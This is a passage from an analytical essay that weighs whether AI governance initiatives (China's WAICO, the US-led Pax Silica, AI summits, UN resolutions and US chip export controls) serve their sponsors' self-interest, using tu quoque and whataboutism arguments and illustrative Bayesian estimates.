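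Hypocrisy can also be evidence that a standard is too demanding. If people with every reason and opportunity to follow their own advice still don't, the advice may be impractical. This supports the symmetry objection, because governments rarely put money and effort into an international initiative without hoping to gain something. A rule that only selfless initiatives deserve trust would exclude nearly all of them.

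But a hypocrite's failure can also confirm the original criticism, a reversal that Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". The father who can't stop smoking shows that smoking is addictive. Likewise, every example of a Western government using AI governance for its own advantage is some evidence that powerful governments, including China's, do this when they can. So people who collect such examples to defend WAICO also give prospective members a reason to be careful with it.

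A variant of the objection says that Washington would behave just as Beijing does if their positions were reversed. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (2011), by Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, examines arguments of this kind. In one example, a general on trial for firebombing civilians says that the enemy would have done the same. Even if this is true, it doesn't excuse her, because people under pressure can do things they wouldn't endorse.

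The United States might well call for open access to chips if it were the country that lacked them. This would suggest that China's support for openness depends on its position and may fade as its industry catches up. It wouldn't show that China's proposals are good for others.

A more awkward hypothetical question, which critics of China have reason to ask themselves, is whether they would object to the same proposal if an ally had made it. Anderson and colleagues think it fair to ask football fans a similar question, whether they would excuse their team's rough play if they supported another team, because loyalty affects how people see a game.

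In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Christoph Lumer argued that pointing out an inconsistency is a fair request for the speaker to resolve it but doesn't show which position to give up. Suppose a critic condemns WAICO solely on the grounds of self-interest but approves of Pax Silica. The critic could withdraw the condemnation, withdraw the approval, or find a relevant difference and keep both. The symmetry objection by itself gives no reason to prefer the first option, which Beijing would like.

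### Good and bad whataboutism

Whataboutism means answering a criticism by asking about some other case. Soviet propagandists were known for it, and would answer complaints about human rights by bringing up American slavery and lynchings. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, argues that the same move can also be part of a good argument. She starts with a boy called Billy, whose father tells him to tidy his room before football practice. Billy objects that his brother Bobby has gone out and left a room that is just as bad. In slightly simplified form, his argument is:

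1. Billy has to tidy his room before he goes out, and Bobby doesn't.
2. Bobby's room is just as untidy.
3. If both rooms are equally untidy and only Billy has to tidy up, the situation is unfair.
4. If the situation is unfair, Billy shouldn't have to do as his father asks.
5. Therefore Billy shouldn't have to tidy his room.

Bowell says the mistake is in premise 4. The father may really be treating Billy unfairly, and if he always picks on Billy, he should think about why. But Billy's room is still a mess, and the father could make things fair by sending Bobby to tidy up as well. Or he may have a good explanation, such as that Bobby has agreed to tidy up when he gets home.

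The same is true of AI governance. If WAICO gave China too much power over its members, an equally lopsided American organisation would deserve criticism too, but it wouldn't make those members any freer. A good example of whataboutism in Bowell's article follows the same reasoning. Jay Marlowe asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainians but not other people fleeing violence. He wanted the country to treat the others better, not to turn the Ukrainians away.

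Sometimes unfairness is a reason to refuse. In another of Bowell's cases, a manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend but excuses a colleague, Rowan, who has a hockey final. Taylor can reasonably ask "What about Rowan?", at least if Rowan hasn't already given up an earlier weekend. This case seems to differ from Billy's because weekend work is a burden for colleagues to share, while Billy ought to tidy his room whatever Bobby does.

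AI governance involves demands of both kinds. If a Chinese company's model hid information about the right to protest from users abroad, the company would wrong those users however American companies behaved. But a demand that China open its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors is more like the weekend shift, because inspections could expose valuable secrets to a rival that had accepted nothing similar. Beijing could fairly ask about the American laboratories and reasonably wait for an answer before it agreed.

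*What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) offers a more general test. It treats whataboutism as a claim that someone has left out relevant evidence. The claim is legitimate if the missing case is relevant and considering it improves the discussion. A government choosing which organisations to join should hear about the drawbacks of both Pax Silica and WAICO, because both are among its options. But Pax Silica's drawbacks are irrelevant to whether a Chinese model censors its answers.

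In one of Casey and Aikin's examples, a speaker condemns a country's treatment of LGBTQ people, and someone replies by asking about state-sanctioned killings of leaders around the world. Casey and Aikin point out that condemning one wrong doesn't require ranking it against all the others. They also warn that a critic can always think of another "what about". A long list of minor questions can make a proposal look weak even if none of them matters much. This could happen to a new organisation such as WAICO as easily as to a new Western treaty.

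Casey and Aikin compare whataboutism with "bothsiderism", a kind of false balance in which someone concludes from the mere fact of a disagreement that the truth lies in the middle or that nobody can know it. Beijing and Washington each accuse the other of using AI governance for selfish ends, but that alone doesn't show that they are equally guilty. One accusation may be better founded than the other, and the only way to find out is to examine each one.

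### How much a benefit proves

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a sponsor's benefit is such weak evidence against an initiative. Call an initiative exploitative if it benefits its sponsor at other countries' expense. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a new initiative has a 30% chance of being exploitative. Suppose also that 99% of exploitative initiatives benefit their sponsors, and so do 95% of the rest. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the initiative is exploitative once the observer learns that its sponsor benefits:

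(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 0.31

The discovery raises the observer's suspicion from 30% to about 31%. It hardly matters because the observer would have expected a benefit anyway.

Now suppose the observer learns instead that the sponsor has sole control of the organisation's decisions, and that this is three times as common among exploitative initiatives, at 60% against 20%. Then the chance is

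(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The table adds the results for the opposite findings. All the figures are illustrative, and each row starts from 30%.

| What the observer learns | How common if exploitative | How common if not | Resulting suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor benefits | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| The sponsor doesn't benefit | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| The sponsor has sole control | 60% | 20% | 56% |
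| The sponsor doesn't have sole control | 40% | 80% | 18% |

Evidence that a sponsor gained nothing would be very reassuring, but on these numbers only about 4% of initiatives would provide it. Asking about control is more useful because either answer changes the estimate substantially.

The threefold ratio is the most debatable number. New organisations may depend on their founders for money and staff, so sole control could be common among harmless initiatives too. If 40% of them had it instead of 20%, suspicion would rise only to 39%. Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A sponsor that controls an organisation's votes probably controls its budget too, so finding control of the budget after control of the votes adds less than the first finding did.

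People may also start with different levels of suspicion towards different countries. A critic might begin at 50% for a Chinese initiative and 20% for an American one, then move to 51% and 21% on learning that both sponsors benefit. The gap was there at the start, so the critic can't justify it by pointing out that China benefits. The symmetry objection is right about this, and it defeats any case against China that relies on benefit alone. The critic needs some other reason for the different starting points, such as the two governments' past conduct.

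The objection doesn't defeat arguments based on real differences between the initiatives, which could favour either side. If China had sole control of its initiative and the United States shared control of its own, the critic's suspicion should rise from 50% to 75% for the Chinese initiative and fall from 20% to 11% for the American one. If instead China shared control and the United States had sole control, the figures should be 33% for the Chinese initiative and 43% for the American one, and the same critic would have to be more suspicious of the American initiative.

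## What sponsors gain from new organisations and summits

How much control a sponsor has over an initiative is better evidence of self-interest than the mere fact that the sponsor benefits. China proposed WAICO and will host it, but on paper China will have one vote, the same as Laos or Lesotho. The United States runs Pax Silica with hardly any written rules.

### WAICO's votes and budget

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed WAICO's founding agreement in August 2026. The agreement, which covers only civilian AI, lists four purposes: making AI available to everyone, expanding international cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't, and dealing jointly with the risks. The organisation's functions are more concrete and include matching AI suppliers with buyers among the members, building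 skills, aligning technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging open-source development.

Any state can apply to join WAICO, but its Council must approve the application. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members: the 29 original signatories and eight that joined soon afterwards. By November there were 38, including Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. Apart from China, none of the countries that lead in making advanced chips or the machines that produce them is a member.

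The Council takes decisions at meetings that at least two-thirds of the members must attend. They first look for a consensus. If they can't find one "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. The smallest number of votes that can carry a decision is therefore two-thirds of two-thirds of the membership, rounded up at each step:

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass at quorum | Votes to pass if all vote | Votes to block if all vote |
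|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. He also worries that a single vote could carry a decision in an organisation of three members. With two members voting, both would have to agree. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, since abstentions don't normally count as voting.

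China therefore has no veto. If all 38 members voted, it would need 12 others to block a proposal and 25 others to pass one. It could refuse to join a consensus, but that would only force a vote.

The Council could start with only three members, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China had become the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. Magliveras expects the Council to settle many important details later, including its own rules of procedure, the chairperson's powers and the scale of members' contributions. Countries that ratify early could write those rules before the others join. In a Council of three, China and one friendly government could pass any decision, although the other two members could also outvote China. Later members could presumably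 revise the rules, but they would need a two-thirds majority.

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council may take account of what each can afford. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside money, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras doesn't mention any limit on how much one donor can give. If Chinese ministries and companies paid for most of the work, they might have more influence than any vote would give them.

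A member can leave by giving a year's written notice and paying what it owes, so joining is fairly safe for a government that is unsure about Beijing. But a country that had come to depend on Chinese training and technology would lose more than its seat on the Council by leaving.

These terms limit China's formal power more than its critics tend to acknowledge, but China could still dominate informally. Most members have modest AI industries, as SESEC points out, and many joined hoping for Chinese help, so they may seldom want to outvote China. An early clue will be who is chosen to run the Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC described the leadership as still unsettled.

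### Pax Silica's looser arrangements

Japan's Foreign Ministry (2025) listed seven original signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories at the launch, but this probably includes countries that signed a few weeks later. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties in the last week of June 2026, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten.

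Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the coalition, said it had 24 members that week, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* repeats this figure but names only 21 members, including the EU. ITIF's count of 25 dates from August. The coalition's members should not be confused with the 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI in June.

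Members have promised one another very little. In the declaration, they "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to "the full stack of technological advancements that are shaping the AI economy" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). When journalists asked Helberg in December 2025 what the signatories had to do, he gave few details apart from sharing information, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, found both the commitments and the membership criteria unclear.

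The June statement is just as loose. The full text, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about a page long. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They set up no budget or voting procedure, and they need no exit clause because they have taken on no duties.

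On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups on subjects ranging from innovation policy to technology security. The declaration does not specify how the governments will carry out their promises (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The EU did not sign the declaration. Singapore signed it one day before the US government issued the chip rule that covered Singapore.

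Pax Silica's money is also uncertain. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the public grant listing put the programme's total funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times sensibly treats this as a discrepancy to clear up, not as proof that the money doesn't exist.

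| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Wider access to civilian AI, cooperation and joint handling of risks | Secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres |
| Membership | Open to all states, with Council approval; 38 founding members | Unclear criteria; 25 signatories by August 2026 |
| Decisions | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | The State Department convenes the group; the June statement has no voting rule |
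| Funding | Members' contributions, donations and project revenue | US aid, plus private and sovereign investment, some of it only planned |
| Exit | One year's notice | No notice period in the June statement |
| Main gains for the sponsor | Diplomatic support, customers, influence over standards | Customers, minerals, investment, less dependence on China |

On these terms, WAICO constrains its sponsor more than Pax Silica does, because China could lose a vote in WAICO, while the United States faces no votes in Pax Silica. Helberg told IANS that Pax Silica was "very flexible" and a "two-way street". Members may influence it, but their influence depends on American goodwill and on how badly the United States needs what they have. Pax Silica's loose terms also protect its members, who have promised almost nothing and so can ignore requests they dislike, while a WAICO member could be on the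 losing side of a two-thirds vote.

How much such a vote would matter is uncertain. Magliveras imagines WAICO one day producing legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty. But the functions he lists are about aligning and coordinating rules, and a power to bind members against their will would normally need clearer wording.

The two bodies also differ in type, since WAICO is a treaty organisation with a broad remit and Pax Silica is mainly an industrial coalition. SESEC sees WAICO's closest counterpart as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group associated with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Pax Silica's open pursuit of American interests shows what kind of organisation the current US administration sets up, but it doesn't show that every Western organisation does the same.

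### What China gains

Foreign critics worry most about the diplomatic benefit. Basu expects China to use WAICO to reach a preliminary consensus among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so they couldn't carry a General Assembly vote alone. China also already had a larger network. Basu notes that it co-chairs, with Zambia, a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building that comprises eighty countries and UN entities. WAICO adds a permanent secretariat, which can prepare common positions all year round, unlike a loose group that holds seminars.

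WAICO should also bring Chinese companies customers. Most of its members have little AI to sell, so when it matches supply with demand, the supply will come largely from China. Yandle advised looking for places where the details of a rule depart from its stated purpose, and here they don't depart very far. If the purpose is to give poorer countries access to AI, it is reasonable to introduce them to sellers, and Basu says that Chinese products are often cheaper and more efficient to deploy than Western ones. It matters whether the platform will list Indian, European and American suppliers on equal terms, because excluding them would give China an advantage by narrowing the members' choice.

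Technical standards could be worth more to China than early sales. A country that builds its public services to Chinese specifications will find it easier to buy Chinese equipment later. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

Access to foreign technology, the motive Henry Gao identified, is a less convincing explanation for WAICO. Its members don't make the advanced chips that China lacks. At most, WAICO can build support for the view that the restrictions are unfair, and one of its stated purposes is to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI. China would gain if others accepted that principle, but so would Kenya or Pakistan, which may also want to buy technology that a larger country prefers to withhold.

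Xi publicly presented WAICO in July as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua. After the Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

WAICO is open to any state, while Pax Silica selects its members, so the charge that Pax Silica is exclusive has some merit. Each policy suits its sponsor. China wants broad diplomatic support, so almost any new member is useful. The United States wants a working supply chain, and the Atlantic Council's analysis shows that the early members closely fit that aim: Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and capital.

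### What the United States gains

American officials are more candid. They have repeated the State Department's point about "advancing national interests" in different words. In June 2026, a department representative told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. Pax Silica is clearly self-interested by the first test set out earlier, the sponsor's own words.

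The most direct gain is sales. The Atlantic Council reports that Pax Silica members are to get "concierge" help in buying American AI products. The June statement goes further and offers them a chance to export "our AI stack" jointly. But the Commerce Department's March guidance for the American AI Export Program appeared to exclude foreign companies. It also didn't mention an initiative "to integrate partner nation companies with the American AI stack", which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, had announced in New Delhi a month earlier. Unless Washington changes those rules, the stack will be mostly America's, with partners as its customers.

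The United States also gets investment and materials. At least three members had committed money through their sovereign wealth funds by spring 2026. The Atlantic Council's analysis warns that the coalition still depends on minerals from countries outside it, and recommends a fund to help those countries refine their own ores. Without such a fund, they could keep exporting cheap raw material while others earn more from processing it.

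The Panama project could give its operators a less obvious benefit, a say in which shippers are trusted. The planned system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and other commercial records, then use AI to help decide which shipments count as low-risk and get faster treatment. Bureaucracy Times raises the questions of who would see the data and how a company refused trusted status could get a mistake corrected. The State Department's guidance for applicants covers conflicts of interest but doesn't settle these questions. Panama's customs officers would keep the legal power to decide, so the project doesn't give Washington control of the canal's cargo. Still, helping to define which shippers are trustworthy gives a government an advantage over its rivals' companies.

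Partners also gain, and some say so openly. When the EU signed the declaration on 25 June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) listed new opportunities for European business among the benefits. The coalition offers India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates a better status than they had under a Biden administration scheme that put them in the second tier of countries for access to AI chips.

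So far, these are largely promises. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes beyond the June statement, though it praises a manufacturing curriculum being developed with Stanford University. Washington can also quickly withdraw partners' access to part of the "full stack". In June 2026, the month of the joint statement, the Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July.

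### Evidence of sincere concern

Both governments could be pursuing these advantages and still be worried about AI. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by citing both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, but a government can easily make such public statements without being worried.

A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, is more informative. It warned about AI escaping human control. The journal guides Party officials' thinking on policy, so its contributors have less reason to try to impress foreigners than a speaker at a Shanghai conference does. The warning is also awkward for a government that wants its companies to adopt AI widely. Neither point is conclusive, because foreign analysts read *Qiushi* closely and its editors know it. But the essay makes it harder to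 argue that Chinese talk of AI risk is meant only for foreign audiences.

China's concern about losing control of AI may be self-interested too. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that nothing in China escapes its control, so it has its own reasons to fear a machine that might. If so, that concern will be most reliable where a loss of control threatens the Party, and less reliable where the danger is surveillance or censorship by the state.

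WAICO's plans so far show little sign of this concern. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work: training and other capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. None is dedicated to the treaty's fourth purpose, dealing with risks. If Chinese leaders are as worried as the *Qiushi* essay implies, they could show it by giving WAICO a programme for testing dangerous models and submitting Chinese models to it first.

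The American record is similarly mixed. The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in the June statement. Helberg, presenting it, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Yet at the same event he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, saying that friends and partners might otherwise suffer cyberattacks. The restriction on Anthropic's models hurt an American company, which suggests that the worry was genuine. But a government that simply wanted to keep the best models at home would do the same, so it's unclear which motive was stronger.

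### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Summits cost their hosts much less than organisations do, and the benefits arrive sooner. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses the phrase "AI summit pageantry" for gatherings where leaders sign voluntary declarations. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), she argues that governments and companies compete to set rules that serve their own interests, and that the meetings can hide how little participants have agreed on.

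Britain had an obvious interest in hosting the first AI safety summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in June 2023 that he wanted the country to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Holding the summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, served that ambition. It offered Britain, a medium-sized power that had recently left the EU, a leading part in a field dominated by American and Chinese companies.

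There is fairly good evidence that Britain also cared about safety. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and the institute went on testing models after the summit. The Bletchley Declaration addressed an unglamorous technical problem, how to make advanced AI do what people intend. Sunak also invited China over the public objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss. The invitation did him some political harm, but it is weak evidence of concern for safety, because a host who only wanted prestige would have wanted China there too. A global AI summit would have seemed less important without the world's second AI power.

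Neither the Bletchley summit nor the Seoul summit that followed in May 2024 produced binding commitments. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety protocols, which Csernatoni regards as useful for transparency but far from enforceable. Her standard is demanding, since she faults both summits for not agreeing to pause high-risk development, which few governments had sought. Still, hosts who wanted a quick agreement would probably settle for voluntary promises, whether their aim was safety or publicity.

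Four months before France's AI summit in February 2025, Csernatoni predicted that Paris would push safety aside in favour of economic growth, and she was largely right. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. France's failure to get Britain's signature shows that treating "the West" as one sponsor can be misleading. The summit also shows that such an event can serve its host's commercial interests without producing a text that everyone else must accept.

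India hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the American delegation used it to promote American products. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who went on to name products from Nvidia, AMD and Google. This was an unusually clear statement of commercial interest for an official at a governance meeting. It is evidence of Washington's aims rather than the summit's, since India had its own reasons for holding it. American products are likely to face competition from homegrown ones in India and other countries that want their own AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis.

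The three meetings support the claim that Western governments use AI diplomacy for their own benefit, though each government sought a different benefit. Britain wanted standing as a centre for AI safety, France wanted investment, and the United States in 2026 wanted sales. China's annual conference in Shanghai offers it some of all three.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which allows a fairly close comparison. The US-led resolution, adopted on 21 March, was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The China-led one, adopted on 1 July, was on international cooperation in building AI capacity. Both passed by consensus, meaning no country asked for a vote. China co-sponsored the US-led resolution, and the United States backed the China-led one.

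Each sponsor wrote its own priorities into its resolution. The American resolution used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which had also appeared in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI the previous October. It also called on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law. According to Basu, the Chinese resolution connected AI with development and national sovereignty. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which suited China's interests because it faced chip restrictions. Very similar wording appeared two years later among WAICO's purposes.

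The texts of the Chinese and American resolutions, and their sponsors' later conduct, give little reason to treat the first as a bid for influence and the second as a contribution to the common good. Both resolutions concerned civilian AI, promised help to developing countries, and created no binding duties. China then continued mass surveillance that is hard to reconcile with the human rights clause it had co-sponsored, and the United States kept restricting chips after accepting the clause on non-discrimination.

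The pair of resolutions shows that an initiative can advance its sponsor's agenda and still be acceptable to the sponsor's main rival. Consensus isn't proof of good faith, though, because governments readily accept a resolution that requires nothing of them. Such agreement seems to have become harder by 2026, because a US administration determined to counter Chinese influence in international bodies has less reason to support a Chinese text merely because it is harmless.

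### How third countries hedge

Most governments outside the two camps already assume that both sponsors are self-interested and plan accordingly. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD, NATO and the African Union. He finds that they are converging on similar goals, including algorithmic accountability and data protection, but disagree about methods. Goals this broad are easy to agree on, so the finding probably overstates how much cooperation will follow, and it is less useful than his account of how regional groups behave.

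The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) works with the United States on technical standards, discusses China's Global AI Governance Initiative with Beijing, and builds skills and infrastructure with India. Turbov calls this "acknowledgement without endorsement, participation without adoption". The African Union has insisted on helping to draft global rules and rejected imported models. Both groups are trying to take what each sponsor offers without accepting its entire approach.

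ASEAN members have made different choices about the new bodies. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brunei, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar joined WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica. The BRICS group of emerging economies is also divided. Brazil, Russia and South Africa are founding members of WAICO, but India signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Signing up with one side doesn't end a country's dealings with the other. The United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which governments promised to act against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, a promise that Combs (2026) emphasised in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American observers worry that the Emirates is also working with China to develop its AI capacity. The Netherlands, home to ASML, whose machines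 print the most advanced chips, hedged by staying out of Pax Silica for months despite repeated American approaches. The National listed it as a member by late June.

Governments don't always speak for their populations. The Philippines agreed to host an economic security zone under Pax Silica, on a site about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people there protested against the plan around the time of the San Francisco meeting (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). The agreement is therefore evidence that the government expected to gain, but much weaker evidence that the people living near the site will. The same caution applies to WAICO's members, several of which don't allow protests on that scale.

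Kazakhstan has joined both. The National's list of Pax Silica members from 25 June 2026 includes it. Three weeks later, its deputy prime minister, who is also its AI minister, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai (China's Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). At the conference the next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership. Of the 21 Pax Silica members that The National names, only Kazakhstan is also on SESEC's list for WAICO.

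Joining both organisations makes sense for Kazakhstan, a mineral producer that borders both China and Russia. It can offer Washington an alternative to Chinese suppliers of raw materials, offer Beijing a respected founding member, and use each relationship to improve its terms in the other. The published terms do not prevent this. If the sponsors simply want their partners to prosper, they should be content to share Kazakhstan. If either demanded that Kazakhstan leave the other's organisation, that would be strong evidence that the sponsor cared more about weakening its rival than helping its partner.

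## Are export controls for security or for advantage?

The US chip controls are harder to defend against the charge of self-interest than any summit, because their targets have no say in them. The US government had a credible military purpose when it introduced them in October 2022. Since 2025 it has also used export controls to raise money, reward a partner and restrain an American company. China has used its own controls on rare earths as leverage in trade talks.

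### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of advanced AI chips and of the equipment and know-how for making them. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The main threshold since 2023 has been 4,800.

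A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold to a restricted buyer has to apply to BIS for a licence, and other departments help review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they reject almost all applications. Under case-by-case review, they judge each one on its merits.

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, outside the reach of ordinary US export law. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made items if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory depends on American design software and machinery, so a Taiwanese manufacturer needs US permission to send an advanced chip to a Chinese customer.

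Chip-making machines were a bigger problem, because Dutch and Japanese manufacturers could have taken over the sales that American ones gave up. After months of US pressure, both governments agreed in January 2023 to impose controls of their own. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered the more advanced of ASML's older lithography machines, as the Netherlands was already withholding the best ones. Neither country's rules named China. Like Washington, the Dutch government had mixed motives. It said it wanted to prevent military use of Dutch products, but it also wanted to preserve the country's technological leadership.

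### The security motive and its price

The Commerce Department announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. CEPA recounts that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies, and would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This aim is openly relative, so China can't share it. But it doesn't show whether Sullivan wanted the lead for military or commercial reasons, because the same chips can train a model to plan air strikes or to sell insurance.

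The best evidence for the security motive is that the controls hurt American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that after Washington put a Chinese company on its restricted lists, that company's American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that Washington hadn't targeted. They also formed fewer new relationships in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the suppliers feared other Chinese buyers would pass the technology on to restricted companies.

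A later version of the study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, reports that the suppliers struggled to make up for the lost business with new customers at home or in politically friendly countries. Their total market value fell by $130 billion, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also declined. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up on mutual funds by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that affected suppliers' share prices dropped as soon as the controls came in, which makes it more likely that the controls caused the losses.

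The $130 billion figure is a fall in share values, which depend on the profits investors expect, so it isn't an annual loss of sales. The study is also about restrictions on selected Chinese firms, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the 2022 chip rules, which apply to China as a whole.

Losses on this scale make it very unlikely that Washington designed the controls to enrich the companies that sell the technology. Chipmakers have lobbied against tighter rules, so they aren't bootleggers in Yandle's sense. But the losses don't rule out a commercial aim for the country as a whole. Suppose the controls cost American chipmakers $10 billion a year and earn American AI developers $15 billion by holding back their Chinese competitors. The country would gain $5 billion overall, and a government that cared only about money might accept that.

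The figures in that example are invented, and the real balance could easily be negative. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues that lost sales to China leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research, which would eventually shrink the lead the controls are supposed to protect. CEPA cites another study, which found that US controls from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. If these studies are right, the controls are a poor way to pursue commercial advantage. But that isn't strong evidence about motive, because the officials who wrote the controls may have expected better results.

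### Reversals since 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with close allies buying chips freely, most other countries facing limits, and China and other arms-embargoed states at the bottom. The Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it wouldn't enforce it. Chip companies and US allies had protested against the rule. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

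Washington may still have cared about security when it dropped a clumsy rule. But BIS used the same announcement to warn companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Together, these steps made it easier for foreign countries to buy American chips and riskier for them to buy the main Chinese alternative. BIS had a legal argument for the warning, since it believed Huawei's chips depended on American technology, but the result also suited Nvidia.

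The administration's deals over Nvidia's sales in China are harder to explain on security grounds. In April 2025, Washington began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 there too, and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance.

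If an H200 would help the Chinese army, it will help just as much after Nvidia has paid the US Treasury a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of the sales argue that China's developers will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and will otherwise help Huawei to improve. That could justify allowing the sales on security grounds, but it doesn't explain why the government needs a share of the proceeds.

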